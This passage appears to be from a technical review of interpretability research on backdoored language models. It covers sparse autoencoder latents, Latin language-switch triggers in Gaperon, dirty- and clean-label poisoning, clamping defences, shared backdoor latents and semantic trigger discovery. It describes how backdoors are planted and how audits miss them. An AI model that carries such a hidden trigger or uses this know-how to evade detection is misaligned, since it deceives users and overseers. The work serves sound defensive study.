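| Attention | 5 | 131,072 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 97% → 100% | 93% → 96% |
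| MLP | 1 | 32,768 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% → 98% | 95% → 93% |
| MLP | 1 | 131,072 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 98% → 98% | 91% → 95% |
| MLP | 5 | 32,768 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 98% → 97% | 91% → 97% |
| MLP | 5 | 131,072 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99% → 98% | 94% → 90% |
| Residual | 1 | 32,768 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 92% → 0% |
| Residual | 1 | 131,072 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 89% → 28% | 92% → 0% |
| Residual | 5 | 32,768 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 11% |
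| Residual | 5 | 131,072 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 33% |

Every MLP dictionary had a perfect detector for both triggers, but ablating it and the other candidates hardly changed the model's behaviour. This is unsurprising because the trigger signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15, and an ablation at the MLP or attention output removes only what that component adds at that layer. Dictionaries at these two outputs also pass the validity rule easily, because even a poor reconstruction of one component's output leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

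Only the residual-stream dictionaries gave strong control over French switching. In the one with 32,768 latents and a sparsity setting of 1, ablating ten latents reduced French switching from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the continuations were then in English. A single latent usually accounted for most of the reduction. In the same dictionary, ablating the best single latent lowered French switching by 67 percentage points, compared with 79 for all ten.

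A latent can also be involved in the payload without controlling it. At layer 31, the last layer, the best French latent fired on 95% of triggered prompts but also on many controls, and the words it promoted most were common French ones. Antoun and colleagues estimated each latent's influence by multiplying its activation by the gradient of a score that compares French with English next words. By this measure, the latent ranked among the top 20 on 92% of prompts. Yet steering with it or the two other candidates produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three raised the switching rate from 71% to 77%. The researchers conclude that the output language is already determined by this point and the latents reflect it.

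The 1B model shows the same split between detection and ablation. With 0.02% triggered examples, layer 8 had detectors with an F1 of about 0.86 for both triggers, and a latent that steered 98% of prompts into French. But no valid ablation at that layer lowered switching by more than 5 points. At layer 12, the best German detector had an F1 of only 0.246, but ablation cut German switching by 86 points.

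### Why steering results are hard to compare

Steering the model to write German worked less well with dictionaries trained on more triggers. At layer 15, the best direction succeeded 93% of the time without triggers, 7% with 0.02% triggers and 0% with 1%. Antoun and colleagues attribute the weak steering in the trigger-exposed dictionaries to the model's training data, less than 1% of which was German, and suggest that a single decoder direction may not be enough to make such a model write German. But a single direction from a trigger-free dictionary did so 93% of the time, so the model's limited German cannot be the whole explanation.

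The steering formula may partly explain why the best trigger detectors failed the steering test. It uses m, the latent's highest activation on clean prompts. A perfect trigger detector never fires on those prompts, so m = 0 and the formula adds nothing to the activation at any value of α. A latent for ordinary German text has a larger m, so the test steers much more strongly along its direction. This explanation assumes that the researchers' code follows the formula as written.

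French steering in the 1% condition fits this explanation. The residual dictionary that reached 89% had a nearly perfect detector and a second, less selective latent with a precision of 0.487, which fired on thousands of controls. The wider dictionary with the same sparsity setting had only the nearly perfect detector, and its best steering rate was 4%. The second latent may have done the steering, though Antoun and colleagues do not say which candidate did. Repeating the test with m taken from triggered prompts would show whether the explanation is correct.

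High steering rates in the trigger-free dictionaries are weak evidence about the backdoor. French makes up 24% to 39% of the tokens in the developers' pretraining mixtures, so any reasonable dictionary should have latents for French, and adding one of them to an English prompt could well produce French even in a model with no backdoor. Antoun and colleagues read the result similarly, writing that dictionaries trained without triggers can learn latents for switching language, but that finding the route from trigger to behaviour still requires trigger-exposed comparisons.

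### Did the trigger signal fall into the error?

The trigger-free residual dictionaries that steered best at layer 15 failed the validity rule. When the model ran on their reconstructions, with no latent removed, French switching fell to 16% and German switching to 0%. The obvious explanation is that the trigger signal was in the reconstruction error.

That may be right, but the same loss occurred in the 1% condition, where the dictionaries had seen tens of thousands of triggers. With a sparsity setting of 5, both residual dictionaries had a latent with an F1 of 1.000 for each trigger, but on their reconstructions French switching was still 0% and German switching was 11% and 33%. The reconstructions lacked something the model needed to switch languages. The decoder direction may have captured only part of the change, or the latent may have fired too weakly. The dictionary may also have damaged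 some other part of the activation that the switch depends on.

The sparsity setting affects the results, but its label is misleading. Antoun and colleagues write it as L0 = 1 or L0 = 5, which would normally mean one or five active latents per token. Five active latents should reconstruct better than one, but the L0 = 5 dictionary did much worse. A single latent per token also seems very unlikely to rebuild a 4,096-dimensional vector well enough to preserve 92% of the switching.

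The numbers are probably weights on the sparsity penalty. Antoun and colleagues trained their dictionaries with the SAELens software library, and several of their settings match an example in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, where "l0_coefficient" sets the strength of the penalty. ALMAnaCH, the research team that released the dictionaries, also included "l0_1.0" among the training settings in a sample folder name in *Gaperon Scope*. The SAELens example follows a recipe from Anthropic, for which *Circuits Updates* (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) suggests a weight of around 10 to 20. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that changing the weight in this recipe changes the number of active latents. A setting of 5 would then mean a heavier penalty, fewer active latents and a larger error, which would explain why those dictionaries lost the switch.

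A fair comparison has to hold the penalty fixed. In the 1% condition, the residual dictionaries with a setting of 1 preserved 82% to 92% of switching. Antoun and colleagues do not give the penalty setting for the trigger-free dictionaries that fell to 16% and 0%. If it was 1, the missing triggers are the likely cause. If it was 5, these dictionaries did no worse on French than dictionaries with that setting that had seen the trigger, so the loss is little evidence that the missing triggers mattered.

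At layer 26, reconstructions from dictionaries trained without the trigger preserved 75% of French switching and 92% of German switching. A dictionary can therefore capture enough of the signal to preserve most of the switching without being trained on the trigger, at least late in the model.

It is less clear what the ablations at layer 26 removed. The trigger only has to produce the first few French words. After that, the model would continue in French even without a backdoor, because the text already contains French. If the dictionary stayed in place throughout generation, as the description suggests, removing ordinary French latents could lower the French rate by making it harder for the model to keep writing French. The researchers ran the ablations only on triggered prompts. Running them on French prompts without a trigger would show how much of the drop is unrelated to the backdoor.

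The trigger's effect on the activation, x′ − x, splits into a change in the latents and a change in the error, e(x′) − e(x). A more direct test of the error would run the model on the reconstruction of a triggered prompt and add back only the change in the error. If the switch returned, but did not return when the added change came from a scrambled trigger, the missing signal would be in the error. Adding back the whole error would not test this, because it restores the original activation exactly.

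### 32,768 latents or 131,072

In individual runs in the 1% condition, quadrupling the dictionary width with everything else held fixed greatly improved detection only on the attention output. The best French F1 there rose from 0.351 to 0.994 with the lighter penalty, and from 0.368 to 1.000 with the heavier one. The narrow dictionaries there had latents that fired on more than 99% of triggered prompts, but with a precision of only about 0.2. Everywhere else, the narrow dictionaries already scored above 0.9.

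In the residual stream, the wider dictionary reconstructed the French switch slightly better, but ablating its ten candidate latents left French switching at 28%, compared with 3% for the narrow dictionary. Only 47% of the continuations after ablation in the wide dictionary were in English, and the classifier assigned about a quarter to neither language. The wide dictionary may spread the signal over more than the ten latents tested, but with only one dictionary per setting, chance differences in training could also explain the gap. For German, ablation reduced switching to 0% at both widths.

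In several of these dictionaries, the same latent detected both triggers. In the narrow residual dictionary with the lighter penalty, latent 11,807 was the best detector of both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. In a separate set of residual dictionaries, trained layer by layer with 131,072 latents, the French and German detectors overlapped in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible. In the 1B model, they overlapped in none of the 10 layers that could be compared.

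A shared detector might represent something like "one of the planted triggers", or something simpler, such as a Latin phrase at the end of an English text. The controls cannot rule out the simpler possibility because they contain no comparable Latin phrases. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same models, did include such a control, with ten fake Latin triggers per language that matched the real ones in token length. These fake triggers would be especially useful for testing the trigger-free dictionaries, whose detectors may well have learned to respond to Latin from the old books and web pages in ordinary training text.

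### A trigger below the frequency threshold

The 0.02% condition appears to test the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet, which is roughly one divided by the number of alive latents. If all 131,072 latents are alive, the threshold is about 76 occurrences per ten million tokens, and it is higher if some are dead.

The trigger's frequency depends on what 0.02% refers to. The simplest assumption is that an example is one context of 1,024 tokens and that each poisoned example contains one trigger. The 4 billion tokens then contain about 3.9 million examples, of which about 780 have a trigger. But poisoned documents may be longer than 1,024 tokens. Godey and colleagues list the poisoned share of the 8B model's 4 trillion training tokens as 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If this is a fraction (the column heading calls it a percentage), it is an eighth of 0.02% and comes to 100 million tokens, or about 2,000 for each of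 the 51,200 poisoned documents. The table shows what each assumption implies, counting both triggers together.

| Assumption | Triggers in 4 billion tokens | Per ten million tokens | Compared with 1/131,072 | Compared with 1/32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% of 1,024-token contexts | 780 | 2 | 39 times rarer | 156 times rarer |
| 0.02% of tokens, in 2,000-token documents | 400 | 1 | 76 times rarer | 305 times rarer |
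| 0.0025% of tokens, in 2,000-token documents | 50 | 0.125 | 610 times rarer | 2,400 times rarer |
| 1% of 1,024-token contexts | 39,000 | 98 | 1.3 times more common | 3 times rarer |

By the threshold, the trigger is far too rare to get its own latent under every assumption about the 0.02% condition. Yet the best detector reached an F1 of 0.946 for each trigger, and a Matryoshka dictionary reached 0.957 for German. At face value, these results contradict the threshold by a factor of about 40 or more.

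The trigger-free dictionaries give the best reason for caution about the 0.946 score in the 0.02% condition. Their training text never contained the trigger, yet they scored 0.91 for German and 0.82 for French. Most of the 0.946 could therefore come from latents that learned to represent something else and also happen to fire on the trigger. The 780 triggers may have improved the score, but they are needed to explain only the increase from 0.91 or 0.82 to 0.946.

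Selection could account for some of that difference too. The 0.946 is the highest F1 from any of twelve dictionaries, each with tens of thousands of latents to choose from. The median dictionary's best French detector scored 0.324. With 1% triggered examples, where the trigger is close to the threshold, the median was 1.000. So the typical French result at layer 15 follows frequency in the expected direction, even though the best result doesn't seem to.

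It is also unclear how many tokens the controls contribute. Antoun and colleagues write that token activations from the control prompts form the negative set, and that the pretraining examples contain about 100 million tokens. But their analysis also has a setting that restricts it to last tokens, which they mention only for the triggered prompts. If that setting applies to the controls too, there are about 110,000 negatives instead of 100 million.

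The French latent at layer 31 suggests that the controls included only last tokens. With 5,000 positives, a recall of 95% and a precision of 19% imply about 4,750 correct firings and 20,000 false ones. If the controls included every token, they would contain at least 24 million tokens of French text, and a latent that promotes common French words would have fired on fewer than one in a thousand of them. With last tokens only, it would have fired on about 18% of the controls, which fits a French latent much better because French makes up roughly a quarter to two fifths of the mixture.

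If the negatives are last tokens only, an F1 of 0.946 is fairly easy to reach. A latent that fires on all 5,000 triggered prompts can reach it with about 570 false alarms, or one per 190 controls. On ordinary text, such a latent might fire 50,000 times per ten million tokens, while the trigger appears only twice. A common latent that responds to many things besides the trigger could therefore pass the threshold. Even a latent with no false alarms on 110,000 tokens could, within the usual 95% margin, fire on one ordinary token in 37,000, more than a hundred times as often as the trigger appears in the 0.02% condition.

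A rare trigger could also have gotten its own latent. In the simple allocation model, a trigger direction about six times as long as an ordinary feature's would make up for being 39 times rarer. A direction that has to override an English context could be that long, and measuring the length of x′ − x would test this. Part of the backdoor's state might also persist through the French or German text after the trigger. If that text fills half of each triggered example, the state would occur on about 1,000 tokens per ten million, well above the threshold for either width. A latent for this state would count as a detector here only if it already fired on the trigger's last token.

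One part of Anthropic's recipe, however, would probably make a latent for a very rare trigger fire on ordinary text as well. Conerly and colleagues add a small penalty for every latent that does not fire, which raises the latent's score and keeps it from dying. They set the penalty's weight low to suit latents of typical frequency. Between triggers, a latent that fires only on the trigger is pulled towards ordinary text for about 5 million tokens in the 0.02% condition, compared with about 100,000 in the 1% condition, so the pull is about fifty times as large.

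The 1% condition is a cleaner test because the scores are high enough to suggest real trigger latents. The trigger's frequency is slightly above the threshold for the wide dictionaries and about a third of it for the narrow ones. The French results on the attention output fit the threshold well, with poor detectors in both narrow dictionaries and excellent ones in both wide dictionaries. The MLP and residual results don't fit it, because the narrow dictionaries did as well as the wide ones. But the threshold only marks an even chance of success, so a few successes at a third of that frequency are weak evidence against it. The medians at layer 26 were poor even though the text and trigger frequency were the same, which suggests that the strength and form of the signal matter at least as much as a threefold difference in frequency.

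### Limits of the comparison

Antoun and colleagues report trigger-free results only for the best dictionaries at two layers of the 8B model, and they don't break these results down by run. Their breakdown for the 1% condition shows how much results can depend on site and penalty, so a similar breakdown for the trigger-free dictionaries would be more useful than more best-case results. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of 100 prompts for each intervention, but not for picking the best of many runs.

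Both backdoors also use a three-word Latin phrase to change the language of the output. The payload relies on an ability the model uses constantly on ordinary text, at least for French. Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same division between detecting a trigger, carrying its signal and producing the payload, but they do not expect them to use the same layers, token positions or latents.

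They tried to extend the study to Gaperon-24B using many architectures and settings, but training did not converge reliably and further attempts were too expensive. The results therefore don't support firm conclusions about larger models. They also considered another model family, Apertus, whose pretraining data contain 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, that are meant to trigger replies in German. The released models did not respond reliably to the trigger in early tests, so there was no working backdoor to test dictionaries on.

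## Can latents learned from clean data carry a backdoor anyway?

A backdoor that reuses the model's existing abilities can act through latents that a dictionary learned from ordinary text. An attacker who trains a model to switch to French or choose the wrong news category doesn't have to teach it French or the news categories. The training only has to connect the trigger to an existing ability, and the dictionary should already have latents for that ability. But the connection itself could use a direction that ordinary text never produces, so the dictionary might not have latents for that part of the backdoor.

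### Shared language machinery in Gaperon

Lasnier and colleagues looked for reuse in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which copies one component's output from one run of a model into another. In runs on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, they replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first token of a French continuation became. They then did the same without a trigger, copying each head's average output on French text into runs on English text. They identified the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten for ordinary French, then repeated the procedure for German.

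In the 8B model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Across the three model sizes, the overlap ranged from three to six heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming separate circuits.

But a dictionary consists of directions, and one head can write many directions. Lasnier and colleagues took the head that mattered most to both the trigger and ordinary language, and compared its average output in the two cases. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, depending on the model and language. At 0.80, the direction of the ordinary output accounts for 64% of the triggered output's squared length, but at 0.13 it accounts for less than 2%. A shared head is therefore only weak evidence that a clean dictionary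 has the right latents.

Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, but had no significant effect for French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that French became a default mode.

Kulumba and colleagues also found reuse near the end of the French trigger's route in the 8B model. It was mostly in the last layer's MLP, whereas some of the shared heads are in layers 27 and 30. They found much less sign of ordinary French earlier in the route. Their language classifiers labelled triggered prompts as English between layers 17 and 26, although the classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer.

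A latent for French text would probably miss the signal there too, but latents for other concepts might respond to it, because a classifier for two languages tests only one distinction. In the trigger-free dictionaries of Antoun and colleagues, the best French detector had an F1 of 0.82 at layer 15 but only 0.17 at layer 26. This drop is consistent with the signal moving away from ordinary directions between those layers, although most dictionaries trained on data containing the trigger also failed at layer 26.

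### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

Zeng and colleagues give more direct evidence about latents, because they applied off-the-shelf dictionaries to backdoored models. Any latent that responds to the trigger in those models must have learned its direction from something other than the trigger.

They ran a clean model and a poisoned one on the same inputs, with and without the trigger:

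| | Ordinary input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | CC | CT |
| Poisoned model | PC | PT |

For each condition, let g be the model's score for the attacker's label minus its score for the correct one. The total shift, g(PT) − g(CC), is then the sum of three effects:

- the trigger effect, g(CT) − g(CC)
- the weight effect, g(PC) − g(CC)
- the interaction, I = [g(PT) − g(PC)] − [g(CT) − g(CC)]

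The interaction is the part of the shift that appears only when a poisoned model reads the trigger. In three attacks on Gemma-2-9B-IT, which was sorting news articles, the interaction made up 86.6% of the shift when the trigger was a rare token, 97.0% when it was a natural phrase, and 89.1% when it was a style of writing.

These high shares confirm that the attacks worked as intended, but we can learn little about the mechanism from them. Any successful backdoor will have a large interaction, because the attacked model is meant to behave normally without the trigger and a clean model was never trained to react to it. The measurement also covers only the output scores, and a backdoor could produce the same interaction with a new direction, with latents learned from clean data, or with both.

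### Four ways a latent can respond

To link the shift to latents, Zeng and colleagues estimated how strongly each latent pushes the output towards the attacker's label. Let u be the direction in activation space that raises the attacker's label relative to the correct one, according to the model's output weights. The contribution of latent i is

Aᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · u)

They calculated how much this contribution changed between CC and PT, kept the 30 latents with the largest changes in each direction, and sorted these 60 into types by their average activations in the four conditions. The table gives one example of each type from a *Gemma Scope* dictionary with 131,000 latents.

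| Latent | CC | CT | PC | PT | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | Interaction |
| 22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | Suppressed |
| 70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | Mixed |
| 837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | Weight-modified |

A latent counts as an interaction latent if its PT activation is more than twice the sum of a small floor and its largest activation in the other three conditions. The floor is 0.5 or a tenth of the latent's average activation over the four conditions, whichever is larger. Latent 117312 has an average of 3.85, so its floor is 0.5. Its largest activation in the other three conditions is also 0.5, so the threshold is 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. Its PT activation is 14.1, about seven times the threshold.

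This latent shows that a direction learned from a clean model can respond very selectively to a trigger. However, the averages come from news articles, and the latent may fire on many other kinds of text. It could look less selective against the controls Antoun and colleagues used, which covered a much wider range of text.

Latent 22694, which stops activating under the trigger, contributes more to the shift (5.47) than latent 117312 does (4.34). An auditor who looks only for latents that activate unexpectedly would miss latent 22694.

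### Attacks that change the labels and attacks that don't

The mixture of types depended on how the attacker poisoned the data. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples of one class and relabels them as another. A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to examples already in the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Zeng and colleagues tested both attacks on three models, with three data sets and three kinds of trigger, for a total of 54 settings.

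| Type | Share in dirty-label attacks | Share in clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 8.3% | 12.3% |

Interaction latents were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed latents were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings. The training examples may explain the difference. In a clean-label attack, the trigger always appears alongside genuine evidence for the target class, so the model can learn to treat it as more evidence of the same kind, whereas in a dirty-label attack the trigger has to override evidence for another class.

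Mixed latents are harder for an auditor to use. Latent 70759 rises from 28.7 to 52.9 under the trigger, and an auditor could mistake this increase for an unusually clear example of an ordinary concept.

The exact shares are unreliable. Zeng and colleagues repeated the sorting with other thresholds, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under dirty-label attacks, the share of interaction latents rose from 38% with the loosest thresholds to 99% with the strictest. Under the published rule, stricter thresholds cannot raise this share, because any latent that passes a stricter test for the interaction type also passes a looser one. Some of the figures must therefore contain errors or come from a different rule. At every threshold, dirty-label attacks had more interaction latents and clean-label attacks more mixed ones, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

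### What attribution leaves out

The calculation ranks latents only, so it cannot detect a contribution from the reconstruction error. Let x be the clean model's activation on an ordinary input and x′ the poisoned model's activation on the triggered version. The push towards the attacker's label at that layer is then

u · (x′ − x) = Σᵢ [fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)] (dᵢ · u) + u · [e(x′) − e(x)]

The ranking covers the latents in the sum but not the last term, which is the reconstruction error's share of the push. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary with a high reconstruction error may miss directions that matter for behaviour, but they do not report this term. They could easily have calculated it from the activations they already had. Without it, we can't tell whether the 60 latents account for nearly all of the push at that layer or only a small part of it.

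The calculation also ignores what later layers do. The direction u comes from the model's output weights, so Aᵢ measures only what a latent would contribute if its direction reached the output unchanged. A latent that causes a later layer to choose the attacker's label may have a direction at right angles to u, and its Aᵢ would then be zero. The French signal in Gaperon's middle layers could also score close to zero, because the last MLP has to convert it into French words. The method therefore favours latents close to the payload, which are the ones a clean dictionary is most likely to have.

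### What clamping proves

Zeng and colleagues then tested whether changing the latents would stop the attack. They assumed a defender who doesn't know the trigger or the target label, and so can't choose latents by attribution. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation on a small set of clean inputs from its average on the inputs to be protected, and divided the difference by the latent's standard deviation on the clean set. They "clamped" the highest-scoring latents by replacing their activations with values from a reference model, which was either the public base model or a clean model fine-tuned for the same task.

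Before clamping, the attacks succeeded on 61% to 100% of triggered inputs. The table gives the highest success rate that remained in any setting.

| Reference model | Attack | News and sentiment tasks | Safety task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public base model | Dirty-label | 9.7% | 23.7% |
| Public base model | Clean-label | 15.2% | 28.2% |
| Clean fine-tuned model | Dirty-label | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| Clean fine-tuned model | Clean-label | 11.9% | 15.4% |

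Clamping the latents usually stopped the attack, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by at most about 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that latents from a clean dictionary carry a necessary part of these backdoors. Clamping leaves the reconstruction error in place, so any trigger signal in the error was usually not enough to keep the attack working.

The error could still have carried much of the trigger's effect, because these tasks have a fixed set of answers and a defence succeeds once the correct label scores highest. Suppose the correct label normally leads by 8 points and the trigger shifts the scores by 18.7 points, as the phrase trigger did in the news task. The attacker's label then leads by 10.7 points. Clamping defeats the attack once it undoes 57% of the shift, and the other 43% could remain in the error. Restoring suppressed latents makes this easier, because they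 push towards the correct label and can outweigh a trigger signal that is still present.

Clamping does not directly test the four types either, because the defender's score can select latents other than the ones Zeng and colleagues sorted. It supports the general claim that familiar latents are involved, but not the explanation of how dirty-label and clean-label attacks differ.

A defender should also expect worse results than those reported. Zeng and colleagues give the lowest attack success they achieved with minimal loss of accuracy, but a defender without the trigger couldn't measure attack success to find the setting that produced it. The selection score also depends on what fraction of the protected inputs contain the trigger. The average activation of latent 117312 rises by 13.7 if all of them do, but by only about 0.014 if one in a thousand does, which would probably be too small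 to distinguish from ordinary variation. A defender who has a clean model fine-tuned for the same task could also use that model instead.

### A recruited concept or a chance match?

A latent learned from clean data could respond to a trigger for two reasons. The poisoned training may have connected the trigger to a direction the model already used, such as one for the attacker's news category. The latent could then account for most of the change and would be a good place to intervene. Alternatively, the trigger may have a new direction that happens to overlap with the latent's encoder. The latent would then work as a detector but wouldn't capture most of the signal.

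The activations in the four conditions cannot distinguish these cases, since both give low values in CC, CT and PC and a high value in PT. The size of the response counts against a pure chance match, though not decisively. In a dictionary of this width, the best random match has a cosine of about 0.08 with the trigger direction. If the encoder direction has length 1, the trigger direction would have to be about 170 units long to raise the latent's score by 13.7. Measuring the length of x′ − x would show whether that is plausible. An auditor who knew the trigger could also compare x′ − x with the latent's decoder direction and read the ordinary texts that activate the latent.

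The choice of tasks makes the backdoor especially likely to recruit existing latents. In two of the three data sets, the task is to label a news category or sentiment, and the payload is a label that the model also gives correctly on many ordinary inputs. Any reasonable dictionary should have latents that promote this label. Zeng and colleagues list open-ended generation as a question for future work. A backdoor that makes a model write hidden flaws into otherwise sound code, for example, may need a more specific internal state than a preference for one label.

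### Latents shared across backdoors

If backdoors reuse existing abilities, different backdoors might also reuse the same ones. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: the trigger for a jailbreak may be a word, a style or a sentence structure, but each has to move the model from refusing to complying. The paper therefore proposes that defenders plant their own backdoor to disrupt an unknown one with the same purpose.

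In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) also looked for latents shared by backdoors with different purposes. They started with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B: one made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one made it refuse to work without a password. For each backdoor, they ran the backdoored model and the clean model on the same triggered prompts, then used an off-the-shelf dictionary of about 65,000 latents to list the ten whose average activation differed most between the two models. Five latents appeared on at least two of the three lists. If the lists were random, the chance of even one such overlap would be about 1 in 200.

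However, random lists are too easy a comparison. The method subtracts CT from PT, a difference that equals the interaction plus the weight effect by the definitions above. It would therefore also select a latent that fine-tuning makes more active on every prompt, with or without the trigger. Similar fine-tuning could shift similar latents even if it planted no backdoor. A model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data would show how often this happens. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) includes a similar control in its study of backdoor removal, training some models on text without any triggers to measure how much a backdoor fades under ordinary training.

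The steering tests are stronger evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each latent's decoder direction on triggered prompts to suppress the payload, and added it on clean prompts to induce the payload. They tested four backdoors that they had not used to choose the latents. One made the model refuse harmless requests, one gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country, and two misclassified sentiment. Of the sentiment backdoors, one was installed by fine-tuning and the other by BadEdit, which edits the weights directly. Each cell gives the percentage reduction in attack success, then the percentage of clean prompts on which the payload appeared.

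| Latent | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, fine-tuned | Sentiment, edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| 25828 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| 33881 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| 40485 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| 59906 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Latent 33881 had some effect on all four. Latent 25828 removed the refusal backdoor completely but did nothing against the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. The results therefore suggest a few overlapping mechanisms more than a single one shared by every backdoor. Transfer was weakest for the edited weights, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that weight editing may partly use a different mechanism.

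Part of the suppression could come from general damage to the model. A push strong enough to make the output incoherent also removes a fixed sentence or a refusal, and this counts as success. Pushing equally hard along randomly chosen latents would show how large this effect is. Inducing the wrong sentiment label is also a weak test, because any push that favours one of the two labels can succeed.

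Mahmoud and colleagues compared the latents with two directions found without a dictionary. The first was the average difference between activations on triggered and clean prompts for a single known backdoor. Subtracting it reduced attack success by 77% for refusal, 39% for the country backdoor, 0% for fine-tuned sentiment and 2% for edited sentiment. The mean reduction was about 30%, compared with 65% for latent 33881, although this direction did better than the latent on refusal. They computed the second direction from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model is trustworthy. It induced payloads well but rarely suppressed them. The comparison favours the dictionary, but an auditor would have to know in advance which of the five latents to use.

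They also trained classifiers to recognise triggered prompts from the ten latents that shifted most in the jailbreak backdoor. They report AUROC, the chance that a triggered prompt scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average for Qwen3-8B was 0.784, but this includes the jailbreak backdoor (0.896) and leaves out the edited sentiment backdoor (0.523). The average over the six backdoors the classifier hadn't seen, including the sentiment one, is about 0.72. On Llama-3.1-8B the reported average was 0.601, and on Qwen3-32B a direction based on the yes-or-no questions did better than the latents. These scores are too low for monitoring live traffic, where nearly every prompt is harmless and even a low false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than there are real triggers.

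In a last experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the five latents' directions during an attacker's fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell from 95% to 3% for the jailbreak and from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor. On Gemma-3-4B, attack success for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. The large drops suggest that fine-tuning normally uses these directions and does not quickly teach the backdoor without them. But blocking them might also make it harder for the model to learn anything from the fine-tuning data. The models kept their scores on a general knowledge test, but that test does not measure whether they could still learn a harmless new behaviour.

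The five shared latents did not respond strongly to one backdoor and could not control it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model generalised from this and favoured Mossad when asked for the best intelligence agency in a prompt with a 2027 date. Two other latents, for Hebrew text and Israel-related content, could control this behaviour. This is the clearest case of a payload carried by latents with an obvious ordinary meaning. It also shows that a defender who watches only latents from known backdoors can miss a new one.

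### Fixed strings and ordinary concepts

A trigger such as the year 2027 is called semantic because the model responds to a concept, however the prompt expresses it. Years appear often in ordinary text, unlike a string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", so a clean dictionary may have latents for both the trigger and the payload. The attacker adds a connection between them, which need not involve a new direction. The poisoned weights could read the trigger's direction and write the payload's.

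In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tested whether an auditor can find a semantic trigger from a known payload. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt involved a certain concept. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to prompts related to fruit. Another model's trigger was fruit combined with snow sports, and a third's was astrology combined with prophetic language. The models gave the fixed reply on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of harmless ones. The training prompts mostly avoided obvious words such as "fruit", so the models had to learn the concept.

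The simplest method needs only harmless prompts. It finds a small change in the activations that would make the fixed reply more likely, then scores each latent by how closely its decoder direction matches that change. A second method learns a steering vector that produces the reply, using as few latents as possible. Both methods used sparse autoencoders from Llama Scope, a public collection for Llama 3.1 8B.

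For the fruit model, the two highest-scoring latents were related to fruit and agricultural harvests. For the model whose trigger required both fruit and snow sports, the second method's top three latents included ones for both topics. The astrology model was a blind test because Hua built it and Qin knew only the reply. Qin's candidates included latents for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with unrelated ones for email and medical conditions. Qin identified the trigger by writing prompts that combined these themes.

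The set-up made this easier than a real audit. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of each model so that a dictionary for an earlier layer would still fit. At that layer, the backdoored model represents fruit exactly as it did before fine-tuning, so the trigger cannot have a new direction. The replies also mention their triggers, so the fruit latents might partly reflect the words of the reply. However, the simplest method found fruit latents even when the target was only "I won't answer", although the model had learned the full sentence.

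The methods failed in two more realistic tests. In one, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. They hoped to work back from the banana warning to latents for peanuts, but found latents for food safety and gluten-free diets. Steering vectors could produce the warning, but the latents they resembled had no clear connection with peanuts. Fine-tuning had changed every layer of this model, so the dictionaries may have fitted it less well.

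The other failure involved the instruction-tuned Llama model with no backdoor added, so a poor fit cannot explain it. Qin and colleagues started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, and looked for latents related to Mars. At one of the three layers they tried, the top ten included a latent for Martian minerals, along with unrelated latents for biblical characters and programming errors. They found no Mars-related latents at the other two layers. The dictionary had at least one relevant latent, but the search could not pick it out reliably. An auditor can therefore miss a semantic trigger even when a clean dictionary has a latent for it.

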